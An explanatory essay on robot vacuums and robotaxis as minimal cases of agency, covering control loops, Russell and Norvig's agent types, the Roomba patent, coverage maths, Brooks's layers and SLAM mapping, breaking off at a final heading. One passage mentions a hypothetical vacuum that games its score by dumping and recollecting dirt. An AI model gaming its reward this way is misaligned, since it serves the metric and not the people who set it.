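# Robot vacuums and self-driving cars as minimal cases of awareness, goals and agency

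## The machines and the basic terms

A robot vacuum cleaner is a small wheeled machine that moves across a floor by itself and sucks up dirt. A driverless car is a car in which software steers, brakes and accelerates with nobody behind the wheel. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Both the vacuum and the car measure their surroundings, move according to what they measure, and do jobs that used to need a person's eyes and hands. People describe both machines in words they otherwise use only for animals and people.

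A robot vacuum under a kitchen table runs into a chair leg. Its bumper moves back a few millimetres and closes a switch. The robot stops, reverses, turns and drives on. If it hits another chair leg, the same thing happens again, and after four or five collisions it is out from under the table. Someone watching will probably say that the robot noticed the chair, was trying to get out and decided to go left.

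Another example is a driverless car that comes up behind a delivery van double-parked in its lane. The car slows, waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic, moves partly over the centre line and passes, leaving some room beside the van's doors. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American robotaxi business, explains in *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) that the room is needed because people can hop out of a double-parked vehicle at any second. A passenger will say the same three things about the car, that it noticed the van, was trying to get past and decided to cross the line.

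Companies and reporters talk this way too. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes the conflict of rules behind the van scene. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so a person stuck behind a stopped truck goes around it. "Now Waymos know to do that, too", the article adds. After a Waymo taxi drove for at least a block on the wrong side of a San Francisco street, the company said the car had changed lanes out of concern for the cyclists ahead, according to The Washington Times (2024). In heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic*, a Waymo in the oncoming lane had "recognized" a risk to a fallen person. This language may be harmless shorthand, but it may also be partly true. To find out which parts are true, it helps to start with a machine that few people admire.

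### A thermostat as the baseline

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature, and it has every part that matters here. A sensor is a device that turns some condition of the surroundings into a signal; the thermostat's sensor is a thermometer. An actuator is a part that changes the surroundings, in this case the heater. Between them sits the controller, which takes in the sensor's signal and sends the actuator a command. The controller of an ordinary thermostat needs only one rule:

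- below 19.5 °C, switch the heater on;
- above 20.5 °C, switch it off;
- in between, leave it as it is.

Suppose the room is at 19.3 °C. The heater comes on and stays on as the air warms past 19.5 and 20, until the thermometer reads just over 20.5. Then the heater goes off and the room cools to just under 19.5, when the heater comes on again. The temperature rises and falls around 20 °C, which engineers call the set point, the value that a controller is designed to keep a measured quantity near.

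This arrangement is a closed loop, because the machine's actions change what it senses next, which in turn changes what it does. A heater on a timer that runs for twenty minutes every hour has no such loop, so it overheats the room on a mild day and leaves it cold when someone opens a window. The thermostat can keep the room warm with the window open if the heater is strong enough, although it has no sensor for windows and no rule about them. The room cools faster, so the reading drops sooner and the heater runs for longer.

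The rule has a one-degree gap because a controller with a single threshold at 20 °C would switch the heater on and off every few moments as the reading flickered around that value. With the gap, the reading alone does not determine whether the heater is on at exactly 20 °C. The heater is on if the room has been warming up and off if the room has been cooling down. So even this device has one bit of memory, though it stores only the state of its own heater and no information about the room.

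The vacuum and the car are also closed loops. When the vacuum turns away from the chair leg, the bumper switch opens and the next command is different. When the car moves over, its cameras get a view past the van. A vacuum without a map has a longer control program than the thermostat's rule, and the car's software is far longer still, but all three have the same loop from sensor to controller to actuator and back through the world.

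That makes the thermostat a useful check on the three sayings. We can say that it notices the cold, tries to keep the room warm and decides when to heat, but few people would insist on any of these descriptions. If "the car noticed the van" is true only in the sense that a thermostat notices the cold, it is true but trivial. Anyone who means more by it needs to explain what the car has that the thermostat lacks.

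### The two products in late 2026

The robot vacuums on sale fall roughly into three kinds. Bump-and-turn models, the cheapest, have a bumper and sensors that detect the edge of a stair, but no map. Mapping models build a floor plan as they drive, often with a laser range finder, and use it to clean in rows and return to the charging dock. Camera-equipped models, most of which also map, have software that classifies objects in the picture, so the robot can steer round a cable or a sock without touching it. The market-research firm IDC, in *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), lists obstacle avoidance and path planning among the features AI is changing. Roborock (2026), the largest maker, advertises a vacuum with an arm, the Saros Z70, which it says can recognise small objects, pick them up and put them away.

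Robot vacuums are mass-market goods. Manufacturers shipped 7.885 million of them worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC figures reported in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%* (박, 2026), a Korean news article on Roborock's market share.

Robotaxis are far fewer, and where they run depends on regulators as well as on engineering. Waymo provides over 500,000 paid driverless trips a week in 15 American cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* mentions a recall of 3,800 vehicles in June 2026, which gives some idea of the fleet's size. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway-patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless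 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended its freeway rides everywhere but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

The largest operator in China is Apollo Go, which belongs to the internet company Baidu. Baidu (2026) reports that Apollo Go operates in 30 cities as of October, which seems to include cities where it is only testing. It carries passengers without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai, but is still doing road tests in London. Engineers grade cars by levels of driving automation, and the cars discussed here are near the top of that scale because nobody on board is expected to take over.

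### Russell and Norvig's ladder

Computer science's standard way of ranking such machines comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which uses both as examples. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The first example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step it senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. The harder example is an automated taxi, which an older edition described as "somewhat beyond the capabilities of existing technology".

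The textbook sorts agents by what their programs use to choose an action. The lowest level is the simple reflex agent, which applies fixed rules to its current sensor reading. In the two-square world, it needs only one rule, which is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) summarize this ranking and place both the thermostat and the vacuum that turns when it hits something at the lowest level.

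A simple reflex agent can perform well. Russell and Norvig call an agent rational if it chooses the actions that it can expect, given the evidence so far and its built-in knowledge, to score best on some performance measure. They claim that no other program can expect to beat the one-rule vacuum if the measure awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps, the layout is known, and clean squares stay clean. But the vacuum does badly if each move also loses a point. Once both squares are clean, it keeps moving between them and scores a net one point per step, when it could score two by standing still.

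It cannot stop because of what it lacks. On a clean square A, the current reading is "A, clean" whether or not there is dirt on B, and no rule about the current reading can separate the two cases. The program needs a stored record that B is already clean. That is the second rung, the model-based reflex agent, which keeps information about parts of the world that its sensors are not picking up at the moment. Adlam and colleagues' example is a vacuum that keeps track of where it has been so as not to clean the same spot twice. It still follows fixed rules, but the rules can now refer to the record as well as to the reading. (If dirt can come back, the record goes out of date, and a good program sends the vacuum to check B now and then.)

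The third rung is the goal-based agent. Its program contains a description of a desired situation and uses the model to work out which actions would lead there. When the owner of a mapping vacuum selects the kitchen on a phone, the program searches the floor plan for a route there from the dock. If the hall door turns out to be shut, the program searches again, without needing a rule about that door. If the owner selects the bedroom instead, the same program produces a different route, whereas a reflex agent would need new rules. A set of university lecture slides, *Intelligent agents*, distinguishes goal-based agents as ones that take future events into consideration.

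A goal only divides outcomes into those that meet it and those that do not. The utility-based agent, on the top rung, gives each outcome a number and picks the action with the highest expected utility,

E(action) = Σ p(outcome) × U(outcome),

where p is the probability of an outcome if the machine takes that action, and U is the outcome's score. Imagine a vacuum with enough charge for one more room. Cleaning a dirty room is worth 10 points; the trip to the kitchen costs 3 in electricity and noise, and the trip to the bedroom costs 1. The kitchen is dirty with probability 0.8 and the bedroom with probability 0.3. The kitchen then comes to 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5, the bedroom to 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × (−1) = 2, and the vacuum heads for the kitchen. A taxi needs something of the kind because, as Russell and Norvig point out, the things one wants from it (a trip that is safe, fast, legal, comfortable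 and profitable) conflict with one another.

The best policy for a machine depends on how it is scored, which the designer chooses. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. It would score highest by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. The designer can avoid this by awarding points for a clean floor instead.

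Real products do not fit neatly on one rung. A vacuum that plans its route on a map still backs away from a chair leg by reflex, and designers can add learning to any of the four types. An observer also cannot always tell the rung from the behaviour, because the ladder ranks what is inside the machine. Russell and Norvig separate the agent function, the complete list of what the machine does after every possible history of readings, from the agent program that produces it. In principle, a giant lookup table could make the two-square vacuum behave exactly like one with a record of B. Such tables grow quickly, though. With four possible readings at each step, there are up to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different histories of ten steps.

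### What the ladder leaves open

The textbook definition makes everything on the ladder an agent, including the bottom rung, so it can't tell us at which rung agency begins. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, lists "humans, robots, softbots, thermostats" as agents. For Russell and Norvig, the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization", and one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4, though this would be of little use. The chapter *Agents*, from another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, goes further and counts anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including the wind and gravity. It reserves the word "purposive" for agents with preferences, but treats it as a modelling assumption whether a given thing, even a dog, has any. On this view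 a thermostat has preferences, which are "embedded" in it and are often really the designer's.

Other writers reserve the word "agent" for more advanced types of program. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. Their definition excludes the thermostat and the bumping vacuum and is closest to the utility-based type. They defend it on the grounds that it fits human deliberation, and they do not claim it is the only correct one. The ranking of types therefore describes well how the programs differ, but it gives no evidence about where the word "agent" starts to apply. A less permissive starting point is to call something an agent if it acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, which raises the questions of what it takes to have a goal and whether agency requires anything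 more.

We therefore still don't know which of the three sayings from the kitchen and the street are literally true, of which machine, or in which sense, and one could be true while another is false. "It noticed" might mean that a sensor reading changed the machine's next movement, that the machine keeps track of the thing once it is out of view, or that the machine has some experience of seeing it. "It was trying" might mean that the machine keeps bringing about a certain result, or that it has an aim of its own. "It decided" might mean that a program compared options, or that the choice belonged to the machine and not to the people who wrote the scores.

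## How a robot vacuum responds without a map

On the weakest reading, "it noticed the chair" means that the vacuum was responsive to the chair. A machine is responsive to a feature of its surroundings if what it does depends systematically on what it senses of that feature.

Responding to something takes more than being affected by it. The sun reliably warms a stone, but the stone has no sensor and performs no action. All the energy that warms it comes from the sun, and physics alone determines how warm it gets. A rubber ball also bounces back from a wall, but the collision alone sends it back. When a chair leg presses on a robot vacuum's bumper, by contrast, the push only closes a switch. The battery supplies the energy for reversing, and the program determines what the robot does when the switch closes. With another program, the same push could make the robot stop or beep.

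A systematic response can involve chance. A robot that turns by a random angle after each collision is still responsive, because the collision changes which movements are likely.

We can find out what a machine responds to by changing one thing in its surroundings and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If a bump-and-turn vacuum behaves the same way when it hits a chair leg as when it hits a wall, it responds to contact but not to the difference between furniture and walls. We can then say it noticed the chair only in the sense that it registered something solid.

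### The control program of the early Roomba

A patent from iRobot, the American company that launched the Roomba, describes such a program in detail. *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass, 2004) sets out the controls of a cleaning robot that has no map. Jones and Mass applied for the patent in June 2002, the year the Roomba went on sale. They describe a preferred design and never mention the Roomba by name, so the robots sold in shops may have had other settings.

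Cost was a major reason for leaving out the map. A robot that drives in neat rows needs a positioning system, and those available at the time were expensive or awkward. RoboScrub, an earlier cleaning robot, needed large bar codes around the room and had to see at least four at once. Another robot, Cye, tracked its position from its wheel rotations. Because wheels slip, the error grew with distance, and Cye had to return to a known spot before it became too large.

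Jones and Mass's robot is round, with two driven wheels and a bumper across the front. Two sensors register the bumper's movement, and the delay between their signals gives the rough angle of the contact. If the right sensor responds first and the left one much later or not at all, the obstacle is on the right. Four infrared sensors point at the floor to detect drops, and another on the robot's right side detects a wall within about two centimetres. The controller also receives a signal when the floor no longer supports a wheel, and it monitors the motors' current. None of these sensors detects dirt, so the robot brushes and sucks wherever it goes, and dirt doesn't affect its route. This makes it harder to say that a clean floor is its goal.

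The program consists of small control routines, which Jones and Mass call behaviours. They all run at once, and a piece of code called the arbiter ranks them and gives one control of the wheels. The table lists the behaviours from highest to lowest priority, except for the three coverage behaviours (wall following, bounce and spiral), which take turns.

| Behaviour | What starts it | What ends it |
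|---|---|---|
| Cliff avoidance | A floor sensor detects a drop | The sensor detects floor again |
| Escape | A motor stalls, the bumper stays pressed in, or bumps come very close together | The robot has finished its turn or found a way along the edge |
| Wall following | The spiral ends in a bump, or the robot has bounced 6 to 13 times | The robot has gone a maximum distance (1.7 to 5.2 m), or meets an obstacle after a minimum distance (1.15 to 3.5 m) |
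| Bounce | Wall following ends | The robot has bounced 6 to 13 times |
| Spiral | The robot starts work, or the average distance between bumps is long | The robot bumps into something or has gone a set distance, such as 6.3 or 18.5 m |
| Straight line | No other behaviour is active | Another behaviour becomes active |

(Elsewhere in the patent the number of bounces is 6 to 15. The program picks the wall-following distances at random within the ranges shown.)

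In the spiral, the robot's turning radius is r = aθ, where θ is the total angle it has turned since the spiral began and a is a constant. Each full turn adds 2π to θ and therefore 2πa to the radius, which is roughly the gap between one loop and the next. Jones and Mass set this gap at half to two-thirds of the cleaning width so that the loops overlap. With loops 10 cm apart, a 6.3 m spiral cleans a disc about 90 cm across, and an 18.5 m spiral cleans one about 1.5 m across. Wheel slip makes the centre drift, so the robot doesn't spiral indefinitely.

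Wall following needs only a yes-or-no signal from the side sensor. When the wall goes out of range, the robot veers slightly right and tightens the turn until the wall is back in range. Then it veers slightly left and tightens that turn until the wall is out of range again. The robot moves along the edge of the room in a shallow wave. It follows the side of a sofa in the same way, since it cannot distinguish a wall from any other solid obstacle.

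In bounce mode, the robot drives straight until it hits something. The program then uses the angle of contact to find the directions that lead away from the obstacle, for example those between 90 and 270 degrees relative to it, and picks one at random. It uses the last bits of a fast timer as random numbers.

The robot returns to its spiral once a running average of the distance between bumps passes a threshold. After every bump, the program adds three-quarters of the old average to a quarter of the latest distance. If the average is 1 m and the robot then crosses 5 m of open floor, the new average is 2 m, and after another run of 5 m it is 2.75 m. The program only compares this average with the threshold, though someone watching might say that the robot has found an open space and is making the most of it.

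### Escape from under the table

The same average explains why the vacuum seemed to be trying to get out from under the kitchen table. Among chair legs, the runs between bumps are short, so the average falls. When it drops below a low threshold, the robot uses its bumper to follow the edge of whatever it hits, until it has turned 60 degrees without a bump or more than 170 degrees in all. When the average drops below an even lower threshold, the robot makes what Jones and Mass call a "panic" turn, spinning through a random angle of 90 to 270 degrees.

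Other escape routines deal with particular traps. If a carpet tassel jams the brush, the brush motor draws more current. A counter goes up by one in each cycle when the current is above a limit, and down by one when it is not. One second of constant jamming adds 600 to the count. If the count is above 600 and rising, the robot makes a small turn. Above 2,400, it switches the brush off for 13 seconds and makes turns after one, four and seven seconds. Each time it does this, it also adds 50 to 90 points to a separate counter, which loses one point a second. Several jams in quick succession push that counter to its maximum, and the robot shuts down.

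The program needs only two counters to escalate its response, which a person might describe as trying one thing, then something more drastic, then giving up. But Jones and Mass had to think of the traps in advance, and their robot cannot invent a response to a trap that none of its routines fits.

The robot also cannot tell apart two situations that produce the same readings. Suppose the wheels have turned far enough for six metres of travel and the bumper has not moved. The robot may be crossing a large empty room, or it may be sitting on a pile of cords with its wheels spinning. Because the robot may be stuck, the program starts a spiral. If the robot hits nothing for another three metres after the spiral, it makes a panic turn. The spiral suits both cases fairly well, because it cleans open floor and may work the robot loose. A designer can sometimes get round an ambiguous reading by choosing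 an action that does no harm in either situation.

### How much floor a random path covers

Jones and Mass define the coverage rate of a robot as its cleaning width times its speed. With a width of 0.17 m and a speed of 0.3 m/s, the rate is 0.051 m² per second, so the robot takes 392 seconds, or about 6.5 minutes, to sweep an area equal to the floor of a 20 m² room. A robot driving in perfect rows would finish the room in that time, while one moving at random would have cleaned some places several times and others not at all.

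The formula for the covered share comes from the theory of searching. Gage (1995), in *Many-Robot MCM Search Systems*, uses it for cheap robots that hunt for mines, and explains it with an urn full of marbles. Someone draws a marble at random, tests it, puts it back and mixes the urn. If there are n marbles, the chance of missing a particular one in a single draw is 1 − 1/n. The chance of missing it in n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which for large n is close to 1/e, or 37%. If the marbles are patches of floor, a robot that has swept an area equal to the floor has therefore missed about 37% of them. Gage's general formula for the share found is

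D = 1 − e^(−pS),

where S is the area swept divided by the area of the floor, and p is the chance that one pass finds the mine or, for a vacuum, picks up the dirt. If one pass always cleans the floor, p is 1, and after t minutes the robot has covered

1 − e^(−t/6.5).

That comes to 63% after 6.5 minutes, 95% after 20 and 99% after 30. Progress slows towards the end because most of the floor the robot crosses is already clean.

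By this formula, a random path takes 3.9 times as long as perfect rows to cover 98% of the floor. Jones and Mass put the figure at about five times. They do not show their calculation, but their figure may be higher because they ask for "high confidence" that the robot has covered 98%, whereas the formula gives only the share covered on average.

Driving in rows helps less if the brush is poor. Gage calculates that a random search needs −ln(1 − p)/p times as much sweeping as a coordinated one to find the same share of the targets. For a vacuum that picks up 90% of the dirt in a pass, the factor is 2.6. For one that picks up half, it is only 1.4, because the robot driving in rows also has to go over the floor repeatedly. This assumes that every pass has the same chance of success. Gage points out that some mines lie deeper than others, so a mine missed on one pass is more likely to be missed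 on the next. The same is presumably true of dirt trodden into a carpet.

The calculation for the vacuum rests on three further assumptions:

- at every moment the robot is equally likely to be anywhere on the floor, regardless of where it has just been;
- it keeps moving at full speed and loses no time turning or escaping;
- it can reach every part of the floor.

Even in an empty room, the first assumption depends on how the robot chooses its direction. Gage cites simulations by McNish in which straight runs between random points covered the centre too heavily and the edges too little. McNish also simulated runs from edge to edge of a circular area with three rules for the bounce. The only rule that gave reliably even coverage made directions close to a right angle from the edge more likely than shallow ones. One of the two rules that failed made all directions equally likely. Jones and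 Mass allow for all directions to be equally likely, but they also mention the option of favouring directions that lead straight away from the wall.

The third assumption fails in corners. The shell of a round robot 34 cm across leaves about 60 cm² of each right-angled corner uncovered, however long the robot runs, though a side brush can reach some of that area.

Doorways reduce coverage more. Suppose a narrow opening joins two rooms of 10 m² each. If the robot does not happen to drive through the opening in 30 minutes, it sweeps the area of the first room about nine times and cleans half of the total floor, while the formula predicts 99%. Jones and Mass call this the robot diffusion problem and compare the robot to a gas released in one of several connected chambers. The gas eventually spreads evenly through all of them, but a robot's battery usually runs out before the robot has covered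 the rooms evenly.

This is why they alternate bouncing with wall following. A robot that keeps close to the wall on its right will follow it round the door frame and into the next room, although it has no sensor or rule for doors. Jones and Mass say that this greatly increases coverage, but they support the claim with drawings of two sample paths and report no measurements. The mechanism is still plausible, because a robot following the wall will reach an opening that a random path would rarely hit.

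### Tortoises, an ant and imaginary vehicles

IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor* traces the Roomba's probable ancestry to the electromechanical "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter began building in Bristol in the 1940s. Walter's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953) describes a three-wheeled machine with a photocell, a contact switch under its shell, two motors and two amplifying valves, which he called nerve cells.

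In the dark, the steering motor keeps rotating the front wheel and photocell while the tortoise drives at half speed. Moderate light stops the steering, so the tortoise heads for the light at full speed. Bright light restarts the steering at half speed, and the tortoise swerves away. If the shell touches something, the switch turns the amplifier into an oscillator. The tortoise then alternates between steering hard while pushing gently and pushing hard while steering gently until it gets free. During that time, this response overrides steering by light, much as an escape behaviour overrides a spiral in Jones and Mass's program.

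Walter also notes that reversing the photocell's connections reverses the effect of light. The same light can therefore attract or repel the machine depending on its wiring, whereas no similar change to a stone could make sunlight cool it.

The tortoises had no memory, but Walter said they showed free will, according to IEEE Spectrum. Each tortoise had a small lamp that went out when its photocell received enough light. In front of a mirror, the tortoise approached the reflection of its own lamp. The lamp then went out, the reflection disappeared, and the lamp came on again. Walter compared the machine to "a clumsy Narcissus" and wrote of self-recognition. The circuit he describes explains the flickering, though no part of it represents the tortoise itself.

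In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued that much of the complexity of an ant's path across a beach comes from the beach. The path is winding and irregular, but the ant is only heading roughly for home and going round each obstacle as it meets it. A robot vacuum's path likewise depends on the room. On an empty rectangular floor, the vacuum drives in straight lines and follows four walls, while the same program produces an intricate path among the legs of a dining table.

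The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles in *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side. If there is a lamp to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Braitenberg jokingly calls the vehicle with straight wires a coward and the one with crossed wires aggressive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in a review of the book that people had built very similar machines in the 1940s and 1950s.

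Braitenberg drew from these machines what he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the introduction to a simulator of the machines, explains that guessing a mechanism from behaviour is much harder than building one that produces the behaviour. One reason is that different mechanisms can behave alike, as with the lookup table that could imitate a vacuum with a memory. Another, which Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes from Braitenberg, is that we tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when we analyse it.

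The law fits the vacuum under the table. An observer who sees it leave by the only gap may think it searched for the exit, and a single escape is not enough to rule that out. Several escapes from the same spot would be better evidence, since a robot with a plan should get quicker or at least take similar routes, and this one will not. The "downhill" half of the law needs some qualification. A vehicle with two sensors and two motors is easy to build but easily gets stuck in corners, and Jones and Mass needed a long list of thresholds and escape routines to keep a robot moving in real homes.

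### Brooks's layers

The idea of running several behaviours at once and letting one override another comes from robotics research in the 1980s. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), the standard design at the time had a sensing system that turned sensor readings into a description of the world, a planning system that used the description to work out what to do, and an execution system that carried out the plan. If one of these failed, the robot could do nothing useful.

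In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks, who later co-founded iRobot, divided a robot's control system by behaviour. He began with a complete control system whose only function was to avoid contact. He tested it, left it unchanged and added another layer on top. Each layer consists of small modules that send one another messages over fixed connections. For a set time, a higher layer can replace a message entering a lower module with its own (suppression) or block a message leaving one (inhibition). Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because the higher layers take over the role of the lower ones.

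The lowest layer, level 0, treats every object that the robot's twelve sonar sensors detect as a repelling force that falls with the square of the distance. It adds up the forces, and if the total is large enough, the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. A separate module stops the robot if something is straight ahead. Level 1 picks a random heading about every ten seconds and combines it with the force from level 0, and the result replaces level 0's command to retreat. Level 2 picks a distant destination and suppresses the random headings while the robot travels there.

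Brooks tried the layers on a real robot in a laboratory and a machine room. With level 0 alone, it moved to a large empty space and stood still until something approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. With level 1 added, it wandered. With level 2 added, it went around people who walked in front of it and still reached its destination. The trials lasted only a few hours, and Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. The trials show that the layers worked together on a real machine, but not how well the robot would have coped with a busy room.

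Brooks's design also differs from Jones and Mass's, whose arbiter is a single piece of code that compares priorities. Brooks has no central module, and each override is a connection between two particular modules. The higher layer overrides the lower one even though the lower one keeps the robot safe. It can do this without causing collisions because level 1 includes the force from the obstacles in its own calculation, and the module that stops the robot keeps running. Brooks later argued that robots could do without internal models, but in 1986 he still considered maps crucial and reserved level 3 for them.

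### A room-covering path with no representation of the room

Jones and Mass's processor has 256 bytes of working memory. Dividing a 20 m² floor into squares measuring 10 cm by 10 cm gives 2,000 squares, and using one bit to mark each as clean or not clean would take 250 bytes. Even this crude map would nearly fill the memory, and the robot would still need a way to find out which square it was on. The memory instead holds data such as the average distance between bumps, the time and distance travelled so far, the behaviour in control and the current motor commands.

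A robot vacuum can cover a room without storing any representation of its layout. It turns back when it hits a wall and gets through a doorway by following the edge. Its path fits the room because each contact with the room changes the robot's course.

The robot has some information about its surroundings. The owner can press a button for a small, medium or large room, which helps set the running time, and the average distance between bumps is a rough measure of clutter. But neither refers to a particular place, so the robot can't use them to return to a spot it missed. It switches itself off once it has run for a minimum time and distance, or when it reaches a maximum time, even if it never found the door to a second room.

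## What an internal model adds, and whether one is needed

A robot vacuum in the bedroom cannot sense a charging dock in the hall. If it drives straight back to the dock when its battery runs low, it must be using information it stored earlier. An internal model is stored information about the surroundings that a machine updates and uses when it cannot sense them directly. A vacuum with such a model can notice a chair in a stronger sense than a bump-and-turn robot can, because the chair still affects the vacuum's route after the vacuum has left the room.

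One way to test whether a machine has an internal model is to change something while the machine cannot sense it. If the owner moves the dock while a robot vacuum with a map is in the bedroom, the vacuum drives to where the dock used to be. A reactive controller, which works from current readings and a few counters, cannot make this mistake because it has no record of the dock's location.

The thermostat's one bit of memory doesn't count as an internal model, and neither does Jones and Mass's running average of distances between bumps, which can't direct the robot to anything out of reach.

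### What a vacuum can do with a map

In 2015 iRobot launched the Roomba 980, which builds a map as it cleans. Earlier Roombas moved "more or less randomly" (MIT Technology Review, 2015), but the 980 drives in parallel lines, like a farmer ploughing a field (New Atlas).

The program makes the robot drive in rows by marking where it has been and sending it to the nearest unmarked place. The marks remain when the robot stops to recharge. The 980 cleans for two hours, recharges and carries on until it has vacuumed a whole level of the home, according to HotHardware's *$900 iRobot 980 Vacuum Graduates From Meandering Drone To Connected Smart Bot*. After recharging, a bump-and-turn robot would have to start again at random.

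Returning to the dock is a less clear case. A robot without a map can return to a dock that sends out an infrared signal, but only after wandering into range. A robot with a map can plan a route from a room the signal does not reach.

The best example is the no-go zone, a feature of many mapping vacuums. The owner uses a phone to draw a rectangle round the dog's bowl, and the robot stays out of it. Nothing on the kitchen floor marks the rectangle's edge, so no sensor could detect it. The robot can stay out only by comparing its estimated position with a line on its map. A robot without a map would need a barrier or a beacon on the floor.

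### How a robot builds a map

If the robot's estimate of its position is half a metre out, the no-go zone is half a metre out too. The robot therefore has to know where it is, which is difficult in a home that it has never mapped. It needs its position to put a wall in the right place on the map, and it needs the map to work out its position. Simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, is the name for methods that do both together, a little at a time:

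1. The robot moves a short distance, and the program estimates its new position from the rotation of the wheels.
2. The program compares the latest sensor readings with the map so far, and shifts the estimated position until the two agree as well as possible.
3. It adds the new readings to the map, working from the corrected position.
4. When the robot returns to a place that is already on the map, the program checks how far its estimate has drifted and spreads the correction over the path in between.

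Suppose a robot's wheels have turned far enough for 1 m of travel. Its range finder measured 3 m to a wall straight ahead before the move and now measures 2.04 m. These readings imply that the robot has moved only 0.96 m, so the wheels have probably slipped. The program estimates a distance close to 0.96 m because the range finder is more reliable than the wheels. With SLAM, the robot can use any wall or corner on its map to correct such errors, whereas the early cleaning robot Cye had to return to one known spot.

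The sensors differ between products. CIO's *iRobot’s new Roomba 980 vacuum features room-mapping technology and Wi-Fi* compares the 980 with a rival, the Botvac Connect. The Botvac scans the room with a spinning laser and maps it before cleaning. The 980 maps the room while it cleans, using a low-resolution camera that picks out distinctive patterns of light and dark.

### One square of the map

A common kind of map divides the floor into small squares and stores, for each one, the probability that something solid is there. A square that the robot has never measured starts at 0.5. To combine readings, the program converts each probability p into its log-odds,

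L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive when the square is probably occupied and negative when it is probably free. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds when new evidence comes in, and adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying.

Suppose an "occupied" reading would by itself justify a probability of 0.7. It then adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.8473. If a "free" reading by itself justifies 0.4, it adds ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.4055. Three "occupied" readings followed by one "free" reading give these results:

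| Reading | Added to L | New L | Probability that the square is occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 0.50 |
| Occupied | +0.8473 | 0.8473 | 0.70 |
| Occupied | +0.8473 | 1.6946 | 0.84 |
| Occupied | +0.8473 | 2.5419 | 0.93 |
| Free | −0.4055 | 2.1364 | 0.89 |

The program converts L back into a probability by computing 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The single "free" reading barely changes the result, which is sensible if the range finder's beam sometimes misses a thin chair leg. If someone has taken the chair away, the robot needs seven "free" readings in all before the probability drops below 0.5.

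If someone moves a chair after the robot has detected it in one place a hundred times, this method updates the map too slowly. L would be 84.73, and the robot would need 209 "free" readings to change its map. Programmers therefore often cap L. With a cap of 3.5 (a probability of 0.97), nine readings are enough.

The sums also treat each reading as independent evidence. But a mirror can produce the same wrong reading every time from the same spot, and the program counts each repetition as further support.

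A probability close to 0.5 means that the robot has little or no information about what is in the square. If some squares next to free floor are still at 0.5, there is more floor to explore, so the robot can detect that it hasn't finished.

### Three vacuuming tasks

Whether a vacuum needs an internal model depends on what people want it to do. *An Architecture for A Synthetic Vacuum Cleaner*, Firby's early-1990s paper for a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes three versions of the job, each more demanding than the last.

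| Task | What the robot has to deal with | What it has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Furniture that it can clean around by following the edge; things that move between cleanings; people who walk through | Very little |
| Synthetic | Furniture with awkward nooks; objects that need different treatment; instructions such as doing the west side of the room first | A map of cleaned and unexplored carpet, a classification of objects, and a set of plans to choose from |
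| Intelligent | Requests during the job, such as "Do under the sofa first" or "Stay away from the baby" | All of the above, and a description of its own plans that lets it change them on request |

A random walk or an outward spiral is good enough for the simple task. If furniture or people were in the way the first time, the robot can repeat the procedure. The synthetic task needs a map because the robot has to tell situations apart and keep track of which parts of the carpet it has done. It also has to sort objects into those it can move, those it can't, and those, such as children and pets, that are likely to move by themselves.

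Firby thinks a robot with a map still needs reactive control. A plan may call for the robot to move forward two feet, but the robot may slip sideways or a person may step in front of it. In his design, a planner produces only a rough plan, a second program fills in each step when the robot reaches it, and fast feedback loops control the movement.

He also wrongly predicted that the simple vacuum would find little use and that only the intelligent one would be adequate for the home. When the 980 came out, iRobot had more than 14 million robots in people's homes, and the Roombas among them had no map. Firby seems to have understood what each task requires but misjudged which one people would pay for. A random path cleans most of a floor, and millions of buyers apparently found that good enough.

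### Brooks's case against models

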